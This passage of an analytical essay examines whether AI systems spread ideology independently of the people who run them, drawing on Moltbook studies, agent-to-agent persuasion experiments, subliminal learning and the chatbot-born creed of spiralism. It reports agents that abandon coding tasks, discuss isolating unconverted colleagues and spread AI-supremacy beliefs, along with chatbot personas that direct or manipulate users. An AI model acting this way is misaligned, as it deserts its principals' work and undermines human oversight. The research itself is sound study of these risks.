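CoV = s / m

where m is the average interval between an agent's posts and s is the standard deviation of those intervals. Li classified authors with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 authors who had posted at least five times, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

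Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. The first accounts to post about Crustafarianism, AI consciousness and cryptocurrency all had irregular timing. The first to post an anti-human manifesto had timing between regular and irregular. Li could not use timing to classify the first accounts to claim a secret language or to use the phrase "my human", which also appeared in Moltbook's own instructions to agents. No theme came from a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the stories that became famous.

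The tracing is weaker evidence than it seems. If only 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, there is about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that four first posters picked at random would include no autonomous account. The argument therefore depends on whether irregular timing indicates a person.

Irregular timing can have causes other than human intervention. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts with probability q each time, its CoV is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the times it wakes therefore has a CoV of 0.71 and does not count as autonomous, even without human intervention. A long interruption has a larger effect. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours at the start of February. An agent that posted every four hours for ten days, apart from one gap of that length, would have a CoV of about 1.1 and count as human-influenced if the calculation included the gap. Li's results also vary with the period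 measured, with the autonomous share ranging from 9.2% to 47.9% across three-day windows.

Li compared the timing of posts with features of their content, such as promotional wording, and found no significant association (Cramér's V was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li takes this to mean that timing and content reflect different kinds of human influence. That may be right, but the content then doesn't support the timing measure, and Li had no posts of known origin to test the measure on. A separate analysis modestly supports the measure, because some groups of repetitive spam came entirely from accounts that posted at irregular times.

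Li's main check was the shutdown, after which every agent needed a person to log it in again. Li says in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, and in another that scheduled agents did. Crustafarian content fell from 0.51% of the total to 0.18% after the shutdown, which Li reads as a sign that people had been keeping the religion going. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell even more sharply, from 17.2% to 4.4%, so the novelty may just have worn off.

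The timing of posts can also indicate, at most, who triggered them, not who chose their message. An owner can write a religious mission into an agent's personality file and leave it to preach on schedule, which gives a low CoV. Another owner can wake an agent at odd hours, which gives a high CoV, and let it decide what to write.

### Whether the agents converted one another

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, take nearly the opposite view, that religion emerged organically on Moltbook. Their evidence is a keyword analysis and a count of 50 religious communities, including the Crustafarian one, which had 153 posts and 51 subscribers. The keywords show that agents posted about religion, but not why. But they also found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as similar names or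 duplicate posts. They leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or only reproduced patterns from their training text.

Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, think public records alone can't settle how much people prompted the religion. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, is more confident about three agents, and argues that signs of automation in their posts rule out a person controlling them. These agents borrowed Islamic scholars' method of recording who passed on each saying of Muhammad, and used it to check whether software and memories were genuine. Lewis argues that agents tend to use human traditions as metaphors for engineering rather than follow them. If so, an agent could write religious language without anyone's help and still do poorly on the commitment test.

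People probably helped start and promote Crustafarianism, though nobody has shown how much of it they wrote. The evidence is better on whether the agents then recruited one another. Half the accounts in Price and colleagues' data were active for less than two and a half minutes, and Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of Moltbook's communities became inactive within an hour. Li found that about 91% of the content on the six themes was in new posts and 9% in replies. That looks more like broadcasting than agents recruiting one another, but it is weak evidence because a converted agent might also start a new post.

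### Ideas passed between agents in experiments

In an experiment, researchers know who started an idea. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues gave one agent a belief and a drive to spread it, then observed whether other agents adopted it. In their first set-up, six agents shared a coding project. They tested four ideologies: concern for AI welfare, concern for whales, the dominance of one country (China, the United States or Germany), and the dominance of AI over humans. An AI judge read each agent's notes at the end and counted the agent as converted only if it had clearly advocated the ideology in them.

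The two welfare ideologies spread among agents running on either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, while the two supremacist ones generally spread only on Gemini. In a test of more models, AI supremacy also spread on DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some converted agents abandoned their coding tasks, and in the supremacist trials, some discussed isolating colleagues that had not joined. But the first agent did much of the converting itself. When it could message only one colleague, the belief usually did not spread beyond that colleague.

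The second set-up tested more directly whether a belief could pass from agent to agent. An agent with the belief talked to a fresh agent. If the fresh agent adopted the message, the researchers erased the conversation, kept that agent's files and paired it with another fresh agent, for up to ten steps. Some beliefs survived all ten steps mostly intact, but many changed. In one chain, a belief in American dominance turned into a concern for the computer systems that the agents ran on. In another, the demand for AI rights disappeared, and only a promise to treat the next agent as real remained.

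Messages that had lost their ideology kept spreading just as well. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that retelling often moved a message towards something its new holders would accept more readily, as happened with the religions Weber studied. If this also happens outside the laboratory, the surviving message could be one its human author never wanted, which would give it some independence in origin.

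An idea that spread among agents without human effort would still be largely under the control of the people who run them. Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost totally immune, and warned agents often talked others out of the message. Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass the message on, mostly because the work distracted them. More capable models were not always more resistant. When the messages asked for a concrete action instead of a belief, Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the weaker Haiku.

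The experiments probably overstate how well an ordinary opinion would spread, because people started every chain and selected messages that did well. Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an idea will tend to keep spreading if each converted agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance that a meeting leads to a conversion. If half of all meetings led to a conversion, a little over two meetings each would be enough. A forum gives each agent a far larger audience, but the success rate there seems to be tiny. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook, and no message spread well on it by persuasion alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start a self-spreading idea, but no great success.

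### Themes that nobody requested

Kimi K2.5, the AI model that drafted the messages in these experiments, also included material that the researchers had not asked for. Whatever the ideology, the same few themes kept appearing in its drafts. The table shows how often each theme appeared in new drafts and in the messages that spread best. For the neutral request, the researchers removed hints such as references to agents losing their memory.

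| Theme | New drafts, neutral request | New drafts, original request | Messages that spread best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and waves | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Invented technical language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Agents as science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

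Most of the themes are not clearly more common in the last column than in the one before it, and convergence is much rarer there. If the themes were common because they help a message spread, we would expect a clear increase. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the themes come largely from what models associate with spreading an idea. Other models produced them too, except Llama 3.3. Messages without the themes tended to spread less well, especially the harmful ones, although some still spread well.

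Nobody chose these themes the way someone chose whales or German dominance. But hints in the request explain part of the result, since removing them cut the theme of consciousness and persistence from 96% to 53%. The themes also make a weak ideology, closer to a religious vocabulary than a creed. Talk of resonance includes no instructions about what to do or who should rule, and the theme closest to a doctrine, the coming convergence, appeared in only 14% of the messages that spread best.

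Agents can seem to be spreading an idea when they are only using vocabulary their models already share. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that Claude models also produce talk of consciousness and resonance when they converse with themselves. Agents on Moltbook that run on the same few models may all get their talk of memory and rebirth from those models rather than from each other.

Over a longer period, agents on Moltbook did become slightly more alike. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *"Looking for Something Weird to Happen"*, collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the site's launch to mid-June. For 30,076 regularly active agents, they measured how much each agent's posts in a week differed from one another and from the most similar posts by other agents. Over the weeks, individual agents' posts became less varied and slightly more like those of other agents. They also moved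 modestly away from what people wrote on Reddit.

A minority of agents stayed varied and distinctive. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that these agents tended to have owners who valued novelty, supplied broad or unusual material and revised that material when the output narrowed. The study is observational, so it can't show that the owners' efforts caused the difference. It does suggest that agents become alike without human effort and that an unusual outlook may need a person to maintain it. If so, a creed would have trouble staying distinct from the surrounding culture on such a forum without human attention.

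### Conventions and inherited traits

Models can also agree on a convention that nobody planned. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired models and had each pick a name from a list. Models gained points when their choices matched and lost points when they did not, and each could see only its own recent rounds. One name came to dominate the population, although nobody had told the models that they belonged to a group. A population could favour particular names even when its members individually showed no initial preference, and a committed minority could switch the population from an established name to another.

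However, the researchers rewarded agents for agreeing, and a shared name is a convention, like driving on the left, rather than an ideology. Agents that post political views on a forum get no such reward unless their instructions tell them to seek approval. The experiment does show that a group's position need not come from the operator or from any member's initial preference, so testing models one at a time could miss it.

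A model can also pass traits to another through training. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Harmful tendencies passed between models similarly, even after the researchers filtered the numbers for suspicious content.

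The effect generally failed when the two models were built on different base models. A mathematical result in the study helps explain why. If two models start from the same internal numbers, a small step of training one to imitate the other's output on any subject also moves it towards the other in general.

The owl experiment is the best evidence so far that a model could pass a leaning to its successors without anyone choosing to send it. Developers often train new models on text from older ones. A developer could have read the neutral answers in the ChatGPT conversations that taught a Llama model neutrality, but nobody could have found the liking for owls by reading the numbers. A person still has to decide to train the new model, though, and a liking for owls is far simpler than a political outlook. The method also works only on a successor with the same base, so it can't pass a leaning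 to a rival company's unrelated model.

### Creeds that began in chatbot conversations

Some people have spread creeds they first encountered in conversations with a chatbot. The best-known example is spiralism, which the software engineer Adele Lopez named. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) says she went through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts to find cases. Believers regard AI as conscious and as a source of deeper truth, according to The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* notes that the same symbols and language kept appearing for different users. Much of that language, such as talk of resonance, resembles the themes in Kimi's drafts.

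Spiralism reaches new people mainly through its human believers. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that in about 30% of cases, the chatbot's persona began to direct a project that the user carried out. That figure covers only people who already had such a persona, so it doesn't show how common these projects are among chatbot users in general. Users started websites and discussion groups, published manifestos, or saved a description of the persona so that it could reappear in another model, for example when they moved from GPT-4o to Claude. One such group is r/EchoSpiral, where, according to IBTimes UK's *Has AI Just Sparked a New Digital Cult?*, users discuss exchanges with chatbots that seem unusually structured.

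Other AI enthusiasts do not always welcome believers. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* describes moderators banning people who thought they had created a god or become one.

Lopez argues that the personas behave like parasites, whether or not the users consent or act out of altruism. She thinks many users act partly from an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot encouraged. In her view, the persona reproduces through the users' work, as a cold virus spreads through its host's sneezes.

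The comparison explains why a persona that flatters its user might spread further than one that doesn't. But these users choose to write manifestos, run the groups and move a persona to a new model, unlike someone who infects others by sneezing. They hold the creed, maintain it and pass it on, as Weber's carriers do. Someone could reply that believers are part of the movement, just as a church's members are part of the church, so their effort should count as the movement's own. Spiralism might then pass the reproduction test, but as a human movement with unusual scriptures.

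The model still contributes more than a printing press would. No developer is known to have wanted a religion about spirals, and a new user may draw much the same ideas out of the same model without meeting a believer, so the creed could start again even if every spiralist group closed. Papadopoulos and colleagues also raise the possibility that ideas could spread through training data in a self-reinforcing loop. Spiralist manifestos on the public internet could enter a later model's training data and make it more likely to produce the same ideas. People would have written the manifestos, but nobody would have chosen to pass the creed on to that model.

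## Whether AI replaces human carriers or extends their reach

Chatbots supplied the doctrine of spiralism, but people did most of the spreading. Whether AI could replace priests, teachers and party activists therefore depends on how much of the spreading a model can do, as well as on how well it writes doctrine.

### The work that is not speech

A parish priest preaches for perhaps half an hour a week. The rest of the time he organises volunteers, visits the sick, conducts weddings and funerals, and decides what to do about a parishioner who has scandalised the others. A party activist also spends more time on membership lists and lifts to the polling station than on doctrine. Mann has much of this work in mind when he says that ideas need an organisation to carry them.

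An AI agent can already keep a list of members, message them and arrange a meeting. It is probably worse at retaining members who would rather stay at home, since many turn up partly because a neighbour would notice if they didn't.

Ritual is a harder case, because models are very good at producing its words. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) describe language models as extremely well suited to organisational ritual, such as explaining how one's work contributes to the organisation's goals. They also think models could serve as "ideological oracles" that apply a general doctrine to cases its drafters never considered. In their example, a model explains how China's "dual circulation" economic strategy applies to makers of ball bearings, although senior officials have never written guidance on this. Clergy and party theorists spend much of their time on this kind of interpretation.

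A ritual shows people that others are committed, and it does this best when taking part requires effort. If every employee knows that a model wrote everyone's statement of loyalty, the statements are not evidence of loyalty. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem with empathy. People may find a model's message more empathic than a person's but see it differently once they know a model wrote it, perhaps because empathising takes a person effort.

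A model can help apply sanctions by finding people to punish. Farrell and Shalizi cite a report that a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. An agent could flag a proposal as a departure from doctrine, but it could block the proposal or demote its author only if someone gave it that authority. A church, by contrast, can exclude a member from the sacraments on its own authority.

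Human carriers also bargain with rulers and sometimes refuse them. In 390, Bishop Ambrose of Milan told the emperor Theodosius that he would not celebrate the eucharist in the emperor's presence until Theodosius did penance for a massacre at Thessalonica, which he did. Ambrose could insist because Theodosius wanted something from him that he could not easily get elsewhere. A model can refuse a request, but a ruler can usually rewrite the model's instructions or use another model. If a state came to depend on one company's model, the company would gain that bargaining power.

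### The extension argument

The extension argument is that whoever can retrain or withdraw a carrier decides its message. Developers can do both to their models, so on this view AI extends its owners' reach, as a television station does.

In 2025, shortly before he joined the White House, Dean Ball wrote that a chief executive's orders lose fidelity at each level of management. He predicted that thousands or millions of AI agents would instead carry out those orders in unison (quoted in Farrell and Shalizi).

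The first premise is too strong, since an operator can have a lot of control over a model without having precise control. Farrell and Shalizi bet that bureaucracies equipped with language models will be less controllable than critics fear and proponents hope. One reason is that nobody can see clearly which parts of its input a model keeps, so it is hard to bias the model precisely in a chosen direction.

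A defender could reply that a newspaper owner doesn't read every article either, yet most people attribute the paper's editorial line to him because he can fire the editor. That seems right, but only for leanings he would notice.

The second premise does not hold for openly released models, because whoever runs a copy controls it. If that person has no connection with the developer, we can't conclude from the argument that AI extends its developer's reach.

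Even if both premises were true, the ideas that spread further might not be the owner's. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search do. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025) calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

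If this is right, AI extends the reach of the people whose writing went into the training text, and the owner is more like a publisher. But Farrell and colleagues point out that the people who produce information and those who distribute it have opposed economic interests, and that concentrated ownership may let a model's owners take the benefits at other people's expense.

Farrell and colleagues argue against treating models as agents by distinguishing what people do from what cultural technologies do. People perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it, set new goals and invent new beliefs and values. Cultural technologies transmit and organise what people have invented, and would be useless without it. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could one day do the inventing, but in early 2025 they thought all such systems were very far from it. That judgment is now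 somewhat out of date, because agents like those on Moltbook read new information and act on it between human instructions, though mostly towards goals that people have set.

A bigger difficulty with using their view to support the extension argument is that they compare models to markets and bureaucracies as well as to print, and a market is not simply somebody's instrument. A price summarises the decisions of many buyers and sellers, none of whom chose it. Farrell and Shalizi add that such systems regularly seem monstrous to the people they harm, and often operate regardless of what particular groups want. A model could therefore be a technology, with no mind or goals, and still spread a message that no owner decided on.

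### The replacement argument

Those who think AI replaces human carriers of ideology argue that models now write and interpret much of what people read, with leanings that nobody fully chose. They conclude that ideas have gained a carrier that no human group controls.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known writer to argue that AI can carry ideology by itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay about his book *Nexus*, he points out that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but not write commentaries on it or compose a new holy book. AI can do both, so Harari concludes that it is an agent and not a tool.

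Harari is right about the press, but a system can produce new ideas without deciding which ideas to promote. A court preacher writes a new sermon every week, sometimes with an original reading of scripture, and still works for the prince. Harari would presumably reply that AI also makes decisions, and AI agents do make many small ones. But in some of his warnings he assumes that someone is in charge of the AI. In an interview that the IMF (2024) published, he worries that a few countries will monopolise the power of AI and dominate the others, which they could hardly do if nobody controlled it.

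At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he compared AI systems to millions of immigrants who would take jobs, change cultures and perhaps have dubious political loyalties. The comparison fits the argument that AI extends human carriers' reach at least as well as the argument that it replaces them, since an AI system loyal to a foreign government would be that government's instrument.

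Brinkmann and colleagues describe culture as evolving through variation, transmission and selection, and argue that machines now affect all three. Their clearest example of a machine adding something new is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves had, by its own estimate, a one in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. Professional players had improved very little since 1950, but they improved suddenly after AlphaGo appeared. They also began to find moves unlike both earlier human play and AlphaGo's own new moves.

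*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* tested when strategies discovered by machines last among people. The 2025 experiment used 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half the populations had three machine players in the first generation. The machines' strategies lasted among people if the strategies were hard for people to discover unaided, possible to learn and clearly better than the alternatives.

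A political creed usually fails the last condition. A Go player can see that a strategy wins more games, but views about property or authority have no comparable score. Brinkmann and colleagues also contrast AlphaGo with language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what people have written. Some later papers give AI a larger role. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes generative AI systems as beginning to act as independent sources of innovation, and *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a shift from AI that amplifies human culture to AI that generates it.

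The first premise of the replacement argument is hard to assess because nobody knows how much of what people read has been influenced by AI models. Brinkmann and colleagues list measuring this influence as an open challenge. People also choose which models to use, and editors and teachers decide what to pass on. *Technohybridism* (2026) accordingly treats machine-generated language as one input to a process in which people and institutions still select. A defender of the replacement argument could reply that a user who asks one chatbot a question and accepts the answer does little selecting.

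Brinkmann and colleagues note that training on human ratings can lead chatbots to express political views that the organisations deploying them did not intend. But developers chose some political leanings and knowingly kept others.

The conclusion still doesn't follow, because even if nobody chose an AI system's leaning, the people who run the system may be able to change it now.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the harm an ideology could do has been limited by its dependence on human hosts. Ideas that helped a community often spread because the community did well, while those that badly damaged it tended to disappear when it lost out to others. Earlier technologies such as the printing press changed how ideas spread but still needed people to spread them. If AI systems could produce, pass on and consume culture by themselves, an ideology could survive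 without human believers, and this limit would no longer apply.

However, AI systems depend on people too. They run on chips and electricity that companies buy with their customers' money, so an ideology that ruined the customers would endanger the models. A culture without people might also lose its variety. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that repeated training on machine-generated text can narrow a model's outputs to very few traits, and that human contributions may be crucial to preventing this, though they think machines could probably find other ways to stay diverse.

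Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI may also take over most economic work, since they expect a loss of human influence in one area to speed up losses in others. This is consistent, but it makes their claim about culture depend on their claim about the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, argues that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Nobody has yet documented an ideology that lasted among AI systems outside a laboratory without human help.

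### Three cases

Both arguments combine two separate questions: whether AI replaces the people who speak for an ideology, and who decides what its speakers say. Three hypothetical cases show the difference.

| Case | Do people stop speaking for the ideology? | Who can change the message? |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler replaces preachers with an obedient model | Mostly | The ruler |
| Rival firms' models share a leaning | Not necessarily | Each firm, but only in its own model |
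| An open model outlives its maker | Not necessarily | Anyone running a copy, but only in that copy |

Suppose a ruler dismisses the state's 1,000 preachers and has a model write and deliver every sermon. The model has replaced nearly all the human speakers, but it has no autonomy because it does exactly what he tells it to do.

The ruler's reach grows partly because he has got rid of the people who could refuse him. If each of 1,000 preachers independently had a 1% chance of refusing an order, about ten would refuse on average. The chance that all of them would obey is

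0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. With the model, nobody refuses, and the ruler can check the sermon in private before anyone hears it. AI can therefore make ideology less independent of rulers without having any independence itself.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that states need a great deal of voluntary compliance to collect taxes and keep order, and that even autocrats need some popular support or acquiescence. A preacher who can refuse an order gives a ruler one more reason to seek that support.

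A ruler who replaces preachers with a model may also lose a source of information. Preachers hear complaints and can pass them on, whereas the answers of a model trained to uphold the official line may obscure problems from the officials who rely on it. Farrell and Shalizi recall that in Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved to death. They also warn that a model's answers may vary with the wording of a question, which officials could exploit for their own purposes. If local officials can use the ruler's model, they may be able to make it serve their interests as well as his.

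In the second case, five rival firms each supply a chatbot to a fifth of the public, and all five chatbots lean the same way on private property. None of the firms chose this leaning, which came from internet text they all collected and from sample answers written by older chatbots. Newspapers, parties and churches carry on as before, so the models haven't replaced human speakers. But no firm decides the shared message either, and if one retrains its model, four-fifths of the public still get the old leaning. Someone who checks one chatbot against another will find that they agree, and may take this as confirmation.

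Farrell and colleagues give a reason to expect such overlaps: models are most accurate about what is common in their training text and least accurate about what is rare. Models trained on similar text would then tend to share its usual assumptions. Brinkmann and colleagues also describe the opposite possibility, in which models become so personalised that each reinforces its own user's worldview. The shared leaning would then weaken.

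Something like the second case has already happened with a chatbot's personality. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became volatile, defensive and manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. They add that companies now usually modify their public models to prevent this.

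Those companies presumably acted because Sydney was embarrassing. They would have much less reason to remove a mild political leaning that customers liked or didn't notice. Such a leaning could last a long time even though each firm could remove it from its own model. This supports the replacement argument's claim that no human group decides the message. But unlike a church, the five models don't coordinate, and they do nothing to defend the leaning if the firms or a government act to change it.

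In the third case, a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people download them, and the company then goes bankrupt, leaving no owner whose reach the model could extend. The people running the copies could still change the model's original ideological leaning, but it lasts mainly because most of them don't.

A model can stay in use after its maker has closed, just as a dead author's books stay in circulation. If a user describes a later election, the model can apply its outlook to it, and so keep producing the commentary that Harari says a printing press could not write. A book contains nothing about later events, so living interpreters have to apply it to them. Over the years they often adapt the doctrine to new believers, as Weber thought happened with religions, whereas the old model's leaning stays the same until someone retrains it.

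People may also keep using the model for reasons unrelated to its politics. Brinkmann and colleagues mention that LLaMA, an early language model, attracted attention because its relatively small size made it cheaper to use. A school might likewise choose the bankrupt company's model because it runs on old laptops, and its political leaning would come with it. The teachers would still give the lessons and be responsible for them, but part of the message would come from a company that no longer exists.
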